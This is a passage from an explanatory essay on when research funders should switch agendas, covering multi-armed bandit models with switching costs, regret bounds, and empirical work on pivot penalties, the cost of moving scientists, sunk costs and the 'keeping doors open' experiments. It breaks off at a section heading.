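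The funder's decision therefore depends on who else is working on the challenger. If several well-funded groups expect results within a year or two, staying with the incumbent while waiting for them is valuable, and a credence of 0.8 may not be enough to justify a move. If the funder would be the challenger's main supporter, waiting produces little information and the threshold is close to 0.73. Funders can also mistakenly rely on one another for evidence. Two funders with a credence of 0.8 might each stay with the incumbent because each expects the other to test the challenger. If neither does, each ends up with 8, less than the 8.26 it expected from moving.

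Waiting also has value only if the funder will act on the news. The 8.72 in the first example assumes that the funder will move if the outside result is positive. A funder who would find a reason to stay gets only 8. Adner and Levinthal argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that decisions to abandon a project become less structured the more the work itself changes the available choices. A series of investments is then hard to tell apart from simply carrying on. Research is especially prone to this because a team whose original aim has failed can often find a new one.

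A funder can guard against this by recording in advance which result, by what date, would make it switch agendas. Adner and Levinthal accept that organisations can adapt to make option reasoning work in more cases, but warn that such adaptations may leave some discoveries underused. A funder that judged an agenda only by its original aim could abandon it just as the work had turned up something more valuable.

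## How often should one switch over a long run of decisions?

The policies described so far need a prior (initial probabilities for how good each agenda is) and a discount factor. A second tradition in bandit research uses neither. It mainly studies how much a policy can lose over T rounds of choosing among K arms, and how that loss grows with T and K.

The player's loss, called regret, is the reward from playing the best single arm throughout minus the reward the player collects. If one agenda yields 0.6 a round on average and another yields 0.5, a funder who spends 200 of 1,000 rounds on the second has a regret of 200 × 0.1 = 20. When each switch costs c, the player tries to minimise regret plus c times the number of switches.

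A good policy in this tradition has regret that grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A funder who settles permanently on the worse agenda fails this test, because they lose 0.1 every round. With discounting, the same funder may be acting optimally, since distant losses hardly count.

When regret is measured against the best single agenda, a funder can have low regret and still earn far less than was possible. Suppose agenda A yields 1 in each of the first 500 rounds and nothing in the next 500, while agenda B does the reverse. Either agenda alone yields 500, so a funder who collects 500 has no regret, even though switching from A to B after round 500 would have yielded nearly twice as much.

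### Stable rewards

Suppose first that rewards are random but each agenda's average reward stays the same. A policy that does well in every such problem has to keep trying the agendas that look worse, because one of them may only have been unlucky. Lai and Robbins (1985) worked out how often the policy has to try them.

If one agenda succeeds in half of all rounds and another in 60 per cent, each round on the first provides a little evidence that its success rate is 0.5 rather than 0.6 or more, adding 0.0204 on average to the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor has to reach roughly T, because wrongly dropping an agenda can lose a number of successes proportional to T, so the chance of a mistake must shrink as T grows. The funder therefore needs about (ln T)/0.0204, or 49 ln T, rounds on the worse agenda. For T = 1,000 that is 338 rounds, with a regret of 34.

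With a switching cost, the leading term of the smallest achievable regret is still a constant times log T, and the constant does not depend on the switching cost. Agrawal, Hegde and Teneketzis showed this in 1988. In *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, Boone and Maillard (2025) recover the same result from a much more general theory by treating the arm in use as the state of a system and a switch as a move that costs a fixed amount.

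The reason is that the funder can group its rounds on the worse agenda into a few long visits. Suppose the visits last 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and each requires one switch there and one back:

| T | Rounds on the worse agenda | Learning loss | Visits | Switching cost at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 338 | 34 | 9 | 18 |
| 1 million | 677 | 68 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 trillion | 1,354 | 135 | 11 | 22 |

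Each step down the table doubles the learning loss but adds only one visit, so the switching cost slowly becomes negligible relative to the learning loss. At T = 1,000, it is still more than half as large. Doubling the length of each successive visit gives the simplest pattern to count, but a long last visit can overshoot the number of rounds needed. Visits that lengthen more gradually avoid this, and their number still grows more slowly than log T.

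These figures assume a gap of 0.1 between the agendas. If the gap is unknown, the worst case is a gap of about √(K/T), which is small enough to be hard to detect but large enough to matter. Regret then grows as √(KT). *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2019) proves that a player needs only about K log log T switches to achieve this rate, up to logarithmic factors, and cannot achieve it with fewer. Since log log T grows very slowly, from 1.9 at a thousand rounds to 2.6 at a million, the switching cost is again absent from the leading term of the regret.

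### Rewards that can change in any way

The second setting drops the assumption that averages are stable. An adversary fixes every arm's reward for every round in advance, each between 0 and 1. A guarantee against an adversary holds for every possible sequence of rewards, so it is useful even if nobody is working against the funder.

Without switching costs, the best policies choose arms at random and give higher probabilities to arms with better records. In *Better Best of Both Worlds Bounds for Bandits with Switching Costs*, Amir, Azov and colleagues use a rule of this kind whose regret is at most 4√(KT) + 1. For two arms and 1,000 rounds, that bound is about 180. But when the two arms have similar records, the rule picks each about half the time, so it switches in about half the rounds. At c = 1, those switches would cost about 500.

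The standard remedy is blocking. The player divides the T rounds into blocks of length B, chooses one arm for each block, and reviews the choice only when the block ends. This turns the problem into a game of T/B rounds in which every reward is up to B times as large. Leaving out constants, the two parts of the loss are:

- regret: B × √(KT/B) = √(KTB)
- switching: at most c × T/B

Longer blocks increase the first and reduce the second. The two are equal when

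**B = c^(2/3) × K^(−1/3) × T^(1/3),**

and each is then (cK)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). With two arms, 1,000 rounds and c = 1, the blocks should last about 8 rounds, and each part of the loss is about 126. Including the constants from the rule above, the guarantee is about 640, compared with 180 when switching is free.

When rewards can change over time, a switching cost raises the exponent of T in the regret from 1/2 to 2/3, whereas it leaves the rate unchanged when rewards are stable. Dekel, Ding, Koren and Peres proved in 2014 that no policy can avoid this increase, apart from logarithmic factors.

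In this construction, all arms share an underlying level that drifts at random, and one hidden arm is always better than the rest by a small amount ε. A player who stays on one arm sees the level move but cannot tell whether another arm would have yielded more. The player can compare arms only by switching, and movements in the shared level make each comparison noisy. Detecting the advantage takes about 1/ε² switches, again ignoring logarithms, and a player who never detects it loses about εT. The adversary does the most damage by setting ε = T^(−1/3), which makes these two quantities equal. For T = 1,000, ε is 0.1, and the player must either incur the switching costs of about 100 switches or lose about 100 in rewards.

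An ordinary random walk would soon leave the range from 0 to 1, so Dekel and his co-authors set each round's level by adding a random step to the level of an earlier round. They find the earlier round by subtracting the largest power of two that divides the current round's number. Round 12 builds on round 8, and round 8 builds on round 0, so the level in round 12 is the sum of two random steps. Within 1,000 rounds, no level is more than ten steps from the start. The pattern also limits how many useful comparisons the player can get from a single switch.

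The best arm never changes in this example. The difficulty comes entirely from fluctuations that affect every arm at once. A funder faces something similar if a new AI model or a shortage of computing power makes a year good or bad for the whole field. The incumbent's output then rises or falls, but the funder can't tell from this whether a challenger would have done better.

The problem goes away if the funder sees the challenger's results in the same year. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) cites earlier work showing that if the player sees every arm's reward in every round, regret and switching costs together grow only as the square root of the number of rounds, T. A funder that can read other groups' results is closer to that case than one that learns only from its own grants.

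### Is blocking the best that a player can do?

Dekel and his co-authors left a gap. Blocking achieves K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) at c = 1, but their lower bound was smaller by a factor of log T. Gan's preprint reports a proof that the exact rate lies between the two:

**K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) ÷ (log(2 + T/K))^(2/3),**

up to a constant factor and for T large relative to K. If the proof is right, simple blocking is suboptimal, because its loss exceeds the best achievable by a factor that grows without limit, though very slowly.

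The improvement comes from learning more from each switch. Gan's policy still divides time into blocks, but within a block it may switch from one arm to another at a random moment. It then compares the average results just before and after the switch, over windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Rounds close to the switch count most because they fall within every window. This helps because any level shared by both arms has had little time to change between those rounds.

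Switching at random dates also avoids a bias. A funder that always switches after a bad year will tend to see an improvement whatever it switches to, because ordinary years often follow bad ones.

The policy also makes detours, leaving the current arm for a few rounds to play one drawn at random. It is more likely to do this after a poor result, which reduces the harm from a bad choice at the start of a block if poor results tend to come in runs. The policy switches at most four times within a block.

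A funder would struggle to make the same comparison around a switch, because a new agenda's first results reflect recruitment and training more than its quality. The proof is also recent. Gan discloses using large language models for calculations and proof review, and reports having verified the content.

The table shows how the main rates grow for two arms, with c = 1 where switching has a cost. It omits all constants, so each row is useful only for comparing one horizon with another:

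| Setting | Growth term | T = 1,000 | T = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rewards, fixed gap | log T | 7 | 14 |
| Adversary, free switching | √(KT) | 45 | 1,414 |
| Adversary, costly switching, blocking | K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | 126 | 12,599 |
| Adversary, costly switching, Gan's rate | as above ÷ (log(2 + T/K))^(2/3) | 37 | 2,265 |

At T = 1,000, the last figure is lower than the one for free switching, although a switching cost cannot make the game easier. This happens because the figures leave out constants. The constant in Gan's guarantee is 310, and until T reaches about 400,000, the guarantee for two arms is no better than picking one arm at the start and never switching.

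### When the player does not know which setting it is in

A funder rarely knows whether rewards are stable. Amir and colleagues propose a policy that begins without blocks and counts its switches. Once the count reaches K^(1/3) × (T/c)^(2/3), which is 126 in the running example, the policy uses blocks for the remaining rounds.

This works because a player can count its switches but cannot observe its regret. Every switch is to or from an inferior arm. If one arm is consistently better, a good learning rule soon plays the inferior arms only rarely, so it also switches rarely and may never reach the limit. Frequent switching late in the run is therefore a sign that the evidence still doesn't clearly favor one arm.

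In the worst case, the policy's loss grows at the same rate as blocking's. If the best arm leads by a constant gap Δ, the policy's loss with two arms is at most about (log T)/Δ² when c = 1. Amir and colleagues also show that any policy with this worst-case protection must lose about 1/Δ² in some problems with a constant gap, or the blocking rate if that is lower. For a gap of 0.1, 1/Δ² is 100, leaving out constants and logarithms.

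### A fixed number of switches

An organisation may also have a limit on how often it can change direction, whatever each change costs. Simchi-Levi and Xu study this case with stable rewards. Let S be the largest number of switches allowed, and let q be (S−1)/(K−1) rounded down to a whole number, or 0 if S is 0. When there are few arms, the lowest achievable regret grows as T^p, where

**p = 1/(2 − 2^(−q)).**

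Because of the rounding, regret falls in steps. Their simplest policy has a regret of about K^(1−p) × T^p, which gives these values for three arms and 1,000 rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Switches allowed | q | Exponent p | Growth term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 | 2/3 | 144 |
| 5 or 6 | 2 | 4/7 | 83 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | 8/15 | 66 |
| no limit | – | 1/2 | 55 |

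With three switches, the policy uses two to try each agenda for 48 rounds and the third to move to the one that looks best. If each round's reward has a standard deviation of about 1, an average over 48 rounds is typically off by about 0.14. The funder might therefore choose an agenda that is worse by that much for the remaining 856 rounds, a loss of about 120. Longer trials would reduce this loss but spend more rounds on inferior agendas.

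A fourth switch doesn't improve the growth rate because the policy needs a fifth to compare all three agendas again. With five switches, it first reviews the agendas after about 83 rounds and drops any that is clearly worse. If all three remain, it tries each again, starting with the one already in use to save a switch. It reviews them again after about 436 rounds and then commits to one. The first trial can be shorter than before because the second review can correct mistakes made in the first.

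Simchi-Levi and Xu warn that their formula describes how regret grows with T, not its value for any particular T. An extra switch could still help a funder with 1,000 rounds, even if the exponent stays the same. They also note that the first four or five steps matter most in practice, and the table shows how quickly the gains shrink.

The result depends on stable rewards. If an adversary chooses the rewards, regret with S switches is about T × √(K/S), ignoring logarithmic factors, according to cited work by Altschuler and Talwar. Regret then falls smoothly as S rises, and halving it takes four times as many switches. With any fixed number of switches, regret grows in proportion to T.

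### Review schedules and short horizons

If the agendas' relative merits are stable, reviews should start early and become rarer, as in the example with reviews after 83 and 436 rounds. If the whole field's output fluctuates unpredictably and the funder sees results only from the agenda it supports, reviews should be evenly spaced. In both cases the funder commits to an agenda between reviews, so that one bad result does not trigger a switch.

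The blocking formula also implies that each block should be four times as long if the switching cost is eight times as large. If there are eight times as many rounds, each block should be twice as long, so the player makes up to four times as many switches in total.

Dividing time into shorter periods does not reduce the proportional loss. If a funder reviews monthly instead of yearly, T becomes twelve times as large, but so does c, because a switch that lost one period's output now loses twelve periods' output. The blocks therefore last just as long in calendar time. The loss as a share of total possible output, (cK/T)^(1/3), is also unchanged, since it depends on c and T only through their ratio.

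For a funder with two agendas, a ten-year programme and a switching cost of one year's output, that share is (0.2)^(1/3), or 58 per cent, and the blocks last about 1.7 years. Neither figure is reliable with so few rounds. With two-year blocks and yearly rounds, the guarantee, including constants, is that the loss will be no more than 32. But a funder that stayed on the worst agenda for all ten years would lose only 10.

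The result for stable rewards is no more reassuring for a short programme. With success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the formula gives 113 rounds on the worse agenda when T = 10, so the programme would end long before the funder could tell the two apart. With rates of 0.2 and 0.8, it gives only about three rounds, for a learning loss of about 1.7. But at c = 1, a single visit to the worse agenda and back incurs switching costs of 2, which is more than the learning loss and a fifth of the most the programme could produce. A switching cost that is absent from the leading term can still be the largest loss in a short programme, so a funder who will make only a few such decisions needs to compare the values of its actual options.

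## What does changing direction cost researchers, and do people respond to it sensibly?

The examples so far have assumed a switching cost, usually one year of a working agenda's output. Economists have tried to measure the actual cost to researchers, mainly in two ways. They compare the work people produce after moving to a new subject with the work they produce near their old one, or they estimate how much money it takes to make people move.

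### The pivot penalty

In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin, Jones and colleagues made the first kind of comparison for millions of scientific papers and patents. For papers, they measured how far a researcher had moved by comparing the journals cited in the new paper with those the researcher had cited before. The farther a paper is from its author's earlier work, the less impact it has on average. Hill and colleagues call this loss the pivot penalty.

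Such a pattern could arise even if moving did no harm. Researchers whose old line of work is yielding less have more reason to leave it, and their next papers might have attracted little notice on any topic. Selection could also make moving look less harmful than it is, since some people move because they have seen an unusually good opening. Hill and his co-authors therefore also look at moves that outside events prompted, including the COVID-19 pandemic, and still find a penalty. This makes selection less likely to explain the whole effect, although researchers still chose whether to respond to the pandemic.

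In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version praised the data but suggested other explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. For example, if work in an unfamiliar area takes longer to attract citations, an early count will exaggerate the penalty. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure changes of direction. A measure based on journals would record some movement when a researcher merely starts citing a newly founded journal on the same subject.

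*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants to doctoral programmes also face a pivot penalty in admissions if they want to change discipline. These applicants have not yet built up the expertise, contacts and reputation that an established scientist gives up by moving, so losing those assets can't fully explain pivot penalties. Applicants may lack training in the new field, or evaluators may doubt that they fit. The penalty is about three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the target discipline. The paper treats this evidence as suggestive, and applicants who can obtain such a letter may well have worked in the field already.

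Students admitted from other disciplines are less likely to graduate than their classmates and no more likely to produce exceptionally successful work. If admissions committees were merely prejudiced against outsiders, the ones they admitted should do better than their classmates, because they had to meet a higher standard. Part of the penalty outsiders face in admissions therefore probably reflects a real difficulty in changing fields. But these students may also graduate less often because someone who has changed discipline once is more willing to leave for something else.

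### How much money it takes to move a scientist

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated the cost of changing direction using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. Scientists can propose their own topics to the NIH, but it also issues calls for work on particular topics, with money set aside for each. Some scientists already work close to a call's topic, while others would have to change direction to apply. If distant scientists need a larger pot of money to apply as readily as close ones, the difference indicates how costly they consider the move.

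Myers measured closeness with an algorithm that compares the text of a call with a scientist's earlier publications and gives more weight to rare terms. Across about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call, the scientist applied in only about 5.5 of every 10,000. In his robustness checks, an increase in similarity of one standard deviation raised the chance of applying by between 12 and 24 in 10,000, depending on the details of the measure. The effect is concentrated among the closest scientists. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

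Money has a much weaker effect. According to the abstract of a 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Together, these figures imply a starting level of about $330,000 a year. The appendix to the published article repeats the fourfold figure and specifies that it refers to expected funding, which takes the chance of winning into account.

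One standard deviation is a small change of topic. In Myers's example, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A typical next project would be a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be one standard deviation closer to the old work. By his estimate, the typical project would need four times the dengue trial's expected funding to be equally attractive to the virologist.

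Several features of the calls could distort this estimate. NIH staff told Myers that they use calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, probably with topics that scientists find less attractive. If the NIH also offers more money for these topics, money will seem less influential than it is, and the cost of moving will look too high. Pressure from Congress could bias the estimate the other way, because disease lobbies tend to favour topics that also offer good scientific opportunities. Calls that offer more money also attract more rivals. When Myers allows for the competition that scientists expect, the estimated effect of money rises by about 70 to 90 per cent.

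His model also assumes that every scientist sees every call. If people rarely notice calls outside their own area, some of their apparent reluctance to move is ignorance of the opportunity. But applications show what scientists are willing to try, whether or not it works. Myers contrasts this with studies that use publications to follow scientists into new fields after a retraction or the death of a leading figure. Those studies miss the moves that led to no publications.

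The fourfold figure is not an estimate of c. Scientists have to spend a grant on research, so a funder who pays more also gets more research. Myers concluded in the published article that more productive applicants may more than make up for the extra cost of targeted calls. In an earlier version, he had found the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about the same. The figure also reflects scientists' tastes. A virologist who loves working on Zika may demand a lot of money to leave it, even if they would be just as productive on something else.

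### One-off cost or lasting loss?

In the bandit models, a researcher incurs the switching cost c once and is then fully productive on the new agenda. But someone who changes fields may remain less productive than people who trained in the new field. Whether the loss is one-time or lasting matters even if the total is the same.

In the earlier choice between a proven agenda that yields 0.8 a year and a speculative one that yields 1 if it works, with β = 0.9, a funder facing a cost of 1 per switch should move only if its credence in the speculative agenda is above 0.73. If switching is free but newcomers always produce a tenth less than the agenda would otherwise yield, the threshold is 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. Over an effective horizon of ten years, the lower output also adds up to a loss of 1 if the agenda works, so the gain from a success falls from 2 to 1 as before. But a failed trial now loses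 only the 0.8 that the proven agenda would have yielded.

A one-off switching cost is a stronger reason to stay with the current agenda than a permanent handicap on the new one. The funder pays the one-off cost even if the new agenda fails at once, and may then have to pay again to return, whereas the handicap matters only if the funder stays on the new agenda.

We can't tell from the pivot penalty whether researchers' losses are temporary or permanent. It compares each paper with its author's earlier work, so once someone has published in a new area, further papers there count as smaller moves. To tell the two apart, a study would have to follow the same people for years after a move and compare them with similar people who stayed. The doctoral study comes closer, since failure to graduate is a lasting outcome, but it follows students who had no established research career to leave.

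Myers's estimate concerns the choice of a single project. A scientist who answers one funding call can return to the old subject when the grant ends. ACSH, an American science advocacy group, quotes Myers as writing in his paper that meaningful long-run change would probably need much larger and more sustained investment.

### What the cost consists of

Neither the pivot penalty nor Myers's price breaks the cost of changing direction into its parts. A funder who wants a figure for a particular move has to add up several parts, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

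| Part of the cost | What the funder or team loses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning time | output while people learn a new subject | included in the totals, not separated |
| Tools and data | anything the new agenda cannot use | prices of equipment |
| Teams | people who leave, and the time to replace them | studies of gaps in funding |
| Reputation and contacts | the trust of people who do not know the newcomers | the effect of a recommendation letter |
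| Notice and wind-down grants | payments after the decision to stop | the funder's own contracts |

Learning time is the easiest switching cost to express in the model's units. A team that produces nothing for six months and then works at half speed for a year loses one year's output, so learning time alone makes c equal to 1.

Myers notes that single pieces of biomedical equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, but this purchase price may be much higher than the cost of leaving an agenda. The team loses nothing if its new agenda can use the same machine, and it may be able to sell the machine if not. The relevant cost is what the team must spend on equipment for the new agenda, minus what it can get for the old equipment.

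A team can also break up when its funding stops, a problem that *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* examines. How much a funder loses this way depends partly on how it leaves. A year's notice gives staff time to find work on a related agenda, where their skills remain useful. If the funder stops at once, they may leave research altogether, which makes it more expensive for the funder to return to the agenda later.

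Notice and wind-down grants also produce some value. Suppose a funder pays for six more months after deciding to stop, and the team spends them finishing experiments and publishing its data. The switching cost, c, should include only the difference between the value of that work and what the money would have achieved elsewhere. If the work is half as valuable as the alternative, the six months add about a quarter of a year to c.

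### Persistence and the sunk-cost error

Money already spent is not part of c, so people who continue because they have already spent a lot are making the sunk-cost error. But past spending usually leaves something behind, such as skills, tools or a working team, that affects what the incumbent will produce.

Two hypothetical research institutes have each spent five years on an agenda that now yields 0.8 a year, and each could switch to one that is certain to yield 0.9. With a discount factor of β = 0.9, the extra 0.1 a year is worth 1 in total. Both directors refuse to switch, saying, "We have put five years into this." A trustee at each institute suspects that the director is making a mistake.

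At both institutes, the new agenda would be worth 1 more than the current one before switching costs. At the first, moving would require different equipment and long retraining, at a cost of 1.5. The institute would end up 0.5 worse off, so its director is right to stay, even if the stated reason is poor. At the second, the two agendas use the same methods and moving would cost only 0.2, so the director gives up 0.8 by staying. Only the second director is making a mistake, but neither institute's trustee could tell from the refusal to move whether it was one.

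The trustees can tell the cases apart with two hypothetical questions. Each trustee first asks the director whether the decision would change if the first five years had cost half as much but left the institute with the same staff, equipment, contracts and prospects. A director whose answer changes is counting sunk costs. The trustee then asks whether the director would move if a donor paid the full cost of moving. The first director should say yes, because the move would then bring a gain of 1. If the second director still says no, the trustee should ask what other loss the director expects. Gaining a reputation for abandoning grantees, for instance, would be a future loss and may be a good reason to stay.

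Records of how long people persist rarely provide such a test. Teams that have spent more have usually built up more specialised skills, so they should often persist longer even if they ignore sunk costs. The scientists in Myers's data prefer topics close to their earlier work, but that could be due to sensible caution, taste or the sunk-cost error. A better test would compare two laboratories that bought the same machine at different prices for reasons unrelated to their work. If the one that paid more kept using it longer, the price would be the likely reason.

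A funder can also easily count the same skills twice. If an experienced team yields 0.8 a year on the old agenda and a new team would yield 0.5, the 0.8 already includes the value of experience, so the funder should not add it again to the cost of leaving. The switching cost c should cover getting the new agenda going and rebuilding the old team if the funder later wants to return.

### Experiments with doors

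In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the switching cost and what each option pays, so can more easily tell whether people switch too much. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, ran four experiments with a computer game in which players choose among three rooms. Each click inside a room pays a few cents, and the amount varies at random. Clicking on another room's door moves the player there but pays nothing. The total number of clicks is fixed, so each switch loses one period's reward, equivalent to c = 1. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, used a version of this game to study the conflict between collecting rewards and exploring.

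For some players, all three doors stayed open. For others, a door shrank with each click the player made elsewhere and disappeared permanently after 15 such clicks in a row, but clicking on it before then restored it. The table shows the average number of switches in games of 100 clicks.

| Version of the game | Doors always open | Neglected doors vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms pay the same on average; players not told | 7.5 | 16.7 |
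| As above, after 100 practice clicks | 5.4 | 13.3 |
| Rooms pay 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents on average | 6.1 | 12.8 |
| Unequal rooms, separate repeat with 35 players | 4.3 | 10.1 |

The threat of losing a door roughly doubled the number of switches in every version. About 14 switches are enough to keep all three doors open for the whole game, but the average player in the first version made more.

Players in that version could have earned the most by choosing any room and staying there. They earned 8 per cent less than this when the doors stayed open and 14 per cent less when the doors could vanish. Shin and Ariely point out that these losses do not prove irrationality, because players had to explore to find out that the rooms were equally good.

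But exploration can't explain all of the switching. Information is worth less as the game goes on, since the player has fewer clicks left to use it. Yet players whose doors stayed open switched 0.75 times during the last ten clicks, the same as their average for the whole game. When doors could vanish, players switched 1.27 times in the last ten clicks.

In the version with unequal rooms, a player needs two or three switches to try every room and settle in the best. With each further switch, the player loses about 1 per cent of what a game can yield, so players with permanently open doors lost roughly 3 per cent through unnecessary switching, and those with vanishing doors roughly 10 per cent. These estimates are probably a little too high, because a careful player might return to a room to check a first impression.

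### Why do players switch so much?

Another experiment tested whether better information would weaken the effect of threatening to remove a door. Some of its 105 players had a practice round, and others learned in advance that all three rooms paid the same on average. Both groups switched less than players who got neither, but the threat still increased their switching. Shin and Ariely found no significant difference between the groups in the size of this increase. With only about 17 players in each of six groups, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

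The clearest sign of waste in this experiment is what the experimenters call pecking, where a player visits a room, clicks once and goes straight back, using three clicks to get one new observation. Pecking was rare, but players did it more often when doors could vanish, averaging 0.36 times per game compared with 0.07 when doors could not vanish.

Players did respond to the price of switching. When each switch cost 3 cents in addition to the lost click, the average number of switches fell from 10.8 to 6.7, a drop of nearly 40 per cent, although the difference was just short of statistical significance. Shin and Ariely say that the charge doubled the cost of a switch but reduced switching only slightly, and that the threat of losing a door still had its effect. However, they also list the average payoff as 10 cents a click, which would mean the charge raised the cost by only 30 per cent.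 If that figure is right, players were quite sensitive to the cost.

The final experiment tested whether players wanted to keep their choices open or just disliked seeing a door disappear. Some players could bring back a vanished door at any time with only the usual click. A vanishing door was no real loss to them, so they should have switched about as often as players whose doors never vanished. They switched 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 for players with permanent doors and 12.8 for those who lost doors for good. Charging 6 or 30 cents to bring a door back made no significant difference. Shin and Ariely attribute the extra switching to a general aversion to loss. The groups were again small, with 91 players divided among five conditions, but this is their best evidence that players made a mistake, because those who could bring doors back for free had no need to switch to keep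 them.

Players in these experiments can change direction more easily than researchers can. A player who enters a new room earns its full payoff from the next click, with nothing to learn and no team to recruit, and a mistake loses a few cents. The experiments therefore don't show that researchers change direction too often. They are more relevant to a funder deciding whether to pay to keep an agenda going. A team that will disperse without a grant is much like a shrinking door, and the funder may support it mainly because letting it disperse feels like a loss. In the game, this aversion makes people switch more, but it could also make a funder slow to leave an agenda.

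Such a payment can be worthwhile if it lowers the cost of coming back. Suppose that a funder with a credence of 0.8 in the speculative agenda leaves the proven one to try it. If the trial fails, which has a 20 per cent chance, the funder would have to pay 1 year's output to rebuild the old team a year later. A small grant that kept the team together during the trial would save an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.18 of a year's output, so the funder should pay up to that much for it. At a credence of 0.95, the grant is worth only 0.045. If the team would stay together anyway, the grant is worth nothing, just as a click to save a door is worth nothing when the player can reopen the door for free.

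## Which assumptions fail when the arms are research agendas?

The classical bandit problem allows only one arm to be played at a time, but a funder can try a new agenda while paying a small grant to keep the old team together. Research breaks most of the problem's other assumptions too. Some of these failures are reasons to stay with the current agenda longer, and others are reasons to leave sooner.

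### Several agendas on one budget

Most research organisations spread their resources widely. The structural biology laboratories that Zhuo (2025) studies in *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* divided nearly a million experimental trials among more than 300,000 projects between 2000 and 2015.

Glazebrook and Minty (2009), in *A Generalized Gittins Index for a Class of Multiarmed Bandits*, extend the index to projects that share a limited resource, such as money or staff. Each active project uses some of the resource, and any set of projects can run together if the total is within the budget. A project's index is the most extra reward it can earn per unit of extra resource:

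**index = highest value of (extra expected discounted reward until stopping) ÷ (extra expected discounted resource used until stopping)**

For an idle project, a start-up cost in money is subtracted from the reward, and one in staff time is added to the resource used. If the one-trial agenda with x = 0.5 and β = 0.9 needs one team and costs 1 in output to start, its indices are still 0.909 in use and 0.727 when idle. If starting it takes an extra team-year instead, the idle index is 5/6.5, or 0.769. Glazebrook and Minty prove that a project's index is at least as high in use as when idle, so the hysteresis band remains when projects share a budget.

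Funding projects in order of their index can leave resources unused. Suppose a funder has three teams. Agenda A needs two of them and has an index of 1.0, while B and C need one and a half each and have an index of 0.9. If the funder starts with A, it has one team left, too few for B or C, and earns 2.0 a year. B and C together would earn 2.7. Glazebrook and Minty therefore suggest multiplying each project's index by the resources it needs and choosing the set with the highest total that fits the available resources. In 100 random problems with four projects each, this rule never fell more than 1.5 per cent short of the optimum, while the simple ranking fell up to 15.8 per cent short. These tests had no switching costs, so they don't show how well the rule performs when there is an incumbent agenda.

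A large portfolio may also make index rules more reliable. According to Niño-Mora, Whittle conjectured that in restless bandits, the average reward per project under the index rule approaches the optimum as the number of projects and the number funded grow in proportion. Glazebrook and Minty credit Weber and Weiss with proving a form of this conjecture.

A divisible budget helps the funder in the running example mainly by letting it try the speculative agenda without losing the old team. As shown earlier, this lowers the credence needed to adopt the agenda from 0.73 to 0.64. Parallel funding therefore narrows the band, provided that keeping the old team going costs little.

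### Fixed costs and rising costs

When a funder can move part of its budget, it matters how the switching cost depends on the size of the move. Suppose moving the whole budget to a challenger would yield 0.15 a year more than staying with the incumbent, and moving part of it would yield the same fraction of that gain. At β = 0.9, a full move is worth 1.5 before costs. The table shows the net gain over staying put under three switching costs: a fixed cost of 1 for each change; the square of the share moved that year, which also comes to 1 for a full move; and that square plus a fixed cost of 0.2 for each change.

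| Plan | Fixed cost | Squared cost | Squared cost plus 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move everything now | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Move half now and half next year | −0.48 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Move a fifth each year for five years | −2.87 | 1.06 | 0.25 |

With a fixed cost, the funder should move the whole budget if the advantage is more than 0.1 a year, and otherwise move nothing. With the squared cost, it should move gradually, and any advantage justifies moving some of the budget. For example, an advantage of 0.02 a year justifies moving a tenth of the budget now, which gains 0.02 in total for a cost of 0.01. A mixture of the two costs favours a few large steps.

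Inaction can also be right when the cost is proportional to the size of the move. *Kinked Adjustment Costs and Aggregate Dynamics* (Bertola and Caballero, 1990) gives the example of a firm that pays to hire workers and pays again to dismiss them. It should not hire someone just before its need for staff stops growing, because it would soon have to pay for the dismissal too. The band of inaction exists because even a tiny move there and back loses money. With a squared cost, a move of 1 per cent costs only 0.0001, so small moves are nearly free.

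According to *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, economists began assuming in the 1960s that adjustment costs rise more than proportionally with the size of the change, to explain why firms spread investment over time. Data on individual plants fit that assumption less well. Hamermesh (1988), in *Labor Demand and the Structure of Adjustment Costs*, found that plants left employment unchanged after small changes in demand and changed it sharply after large ones. Cooper and Haltiwanger (2006), in *On the Nature of Capital Adjustment Costs*, found that a mixture of costs that rise more than proportionally and costs that do not best fitted plant-level data on investment in equipment and buildings.

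Research probably has a mixture of costs too. Negotiating new contracts and winding up a laboratory cost much the same whatever the size of the grant. Recruiting quickly is harder than recruiting slowly, because a small field has few people who can train newcomers. *Comparative statics with adjustment costs* (2022) shows, under very weak assumptions about the cost, that a lasting change in circumstances has a larger effect in the long run than at first. A funder's small first grant to a challenger is therefore a poor guide to how far the funder will eventually move. Fixed and proportional costs widen the band, while costs that rise steeply with the size of the move replace it with a slow adjustment.

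### What a pilot buys

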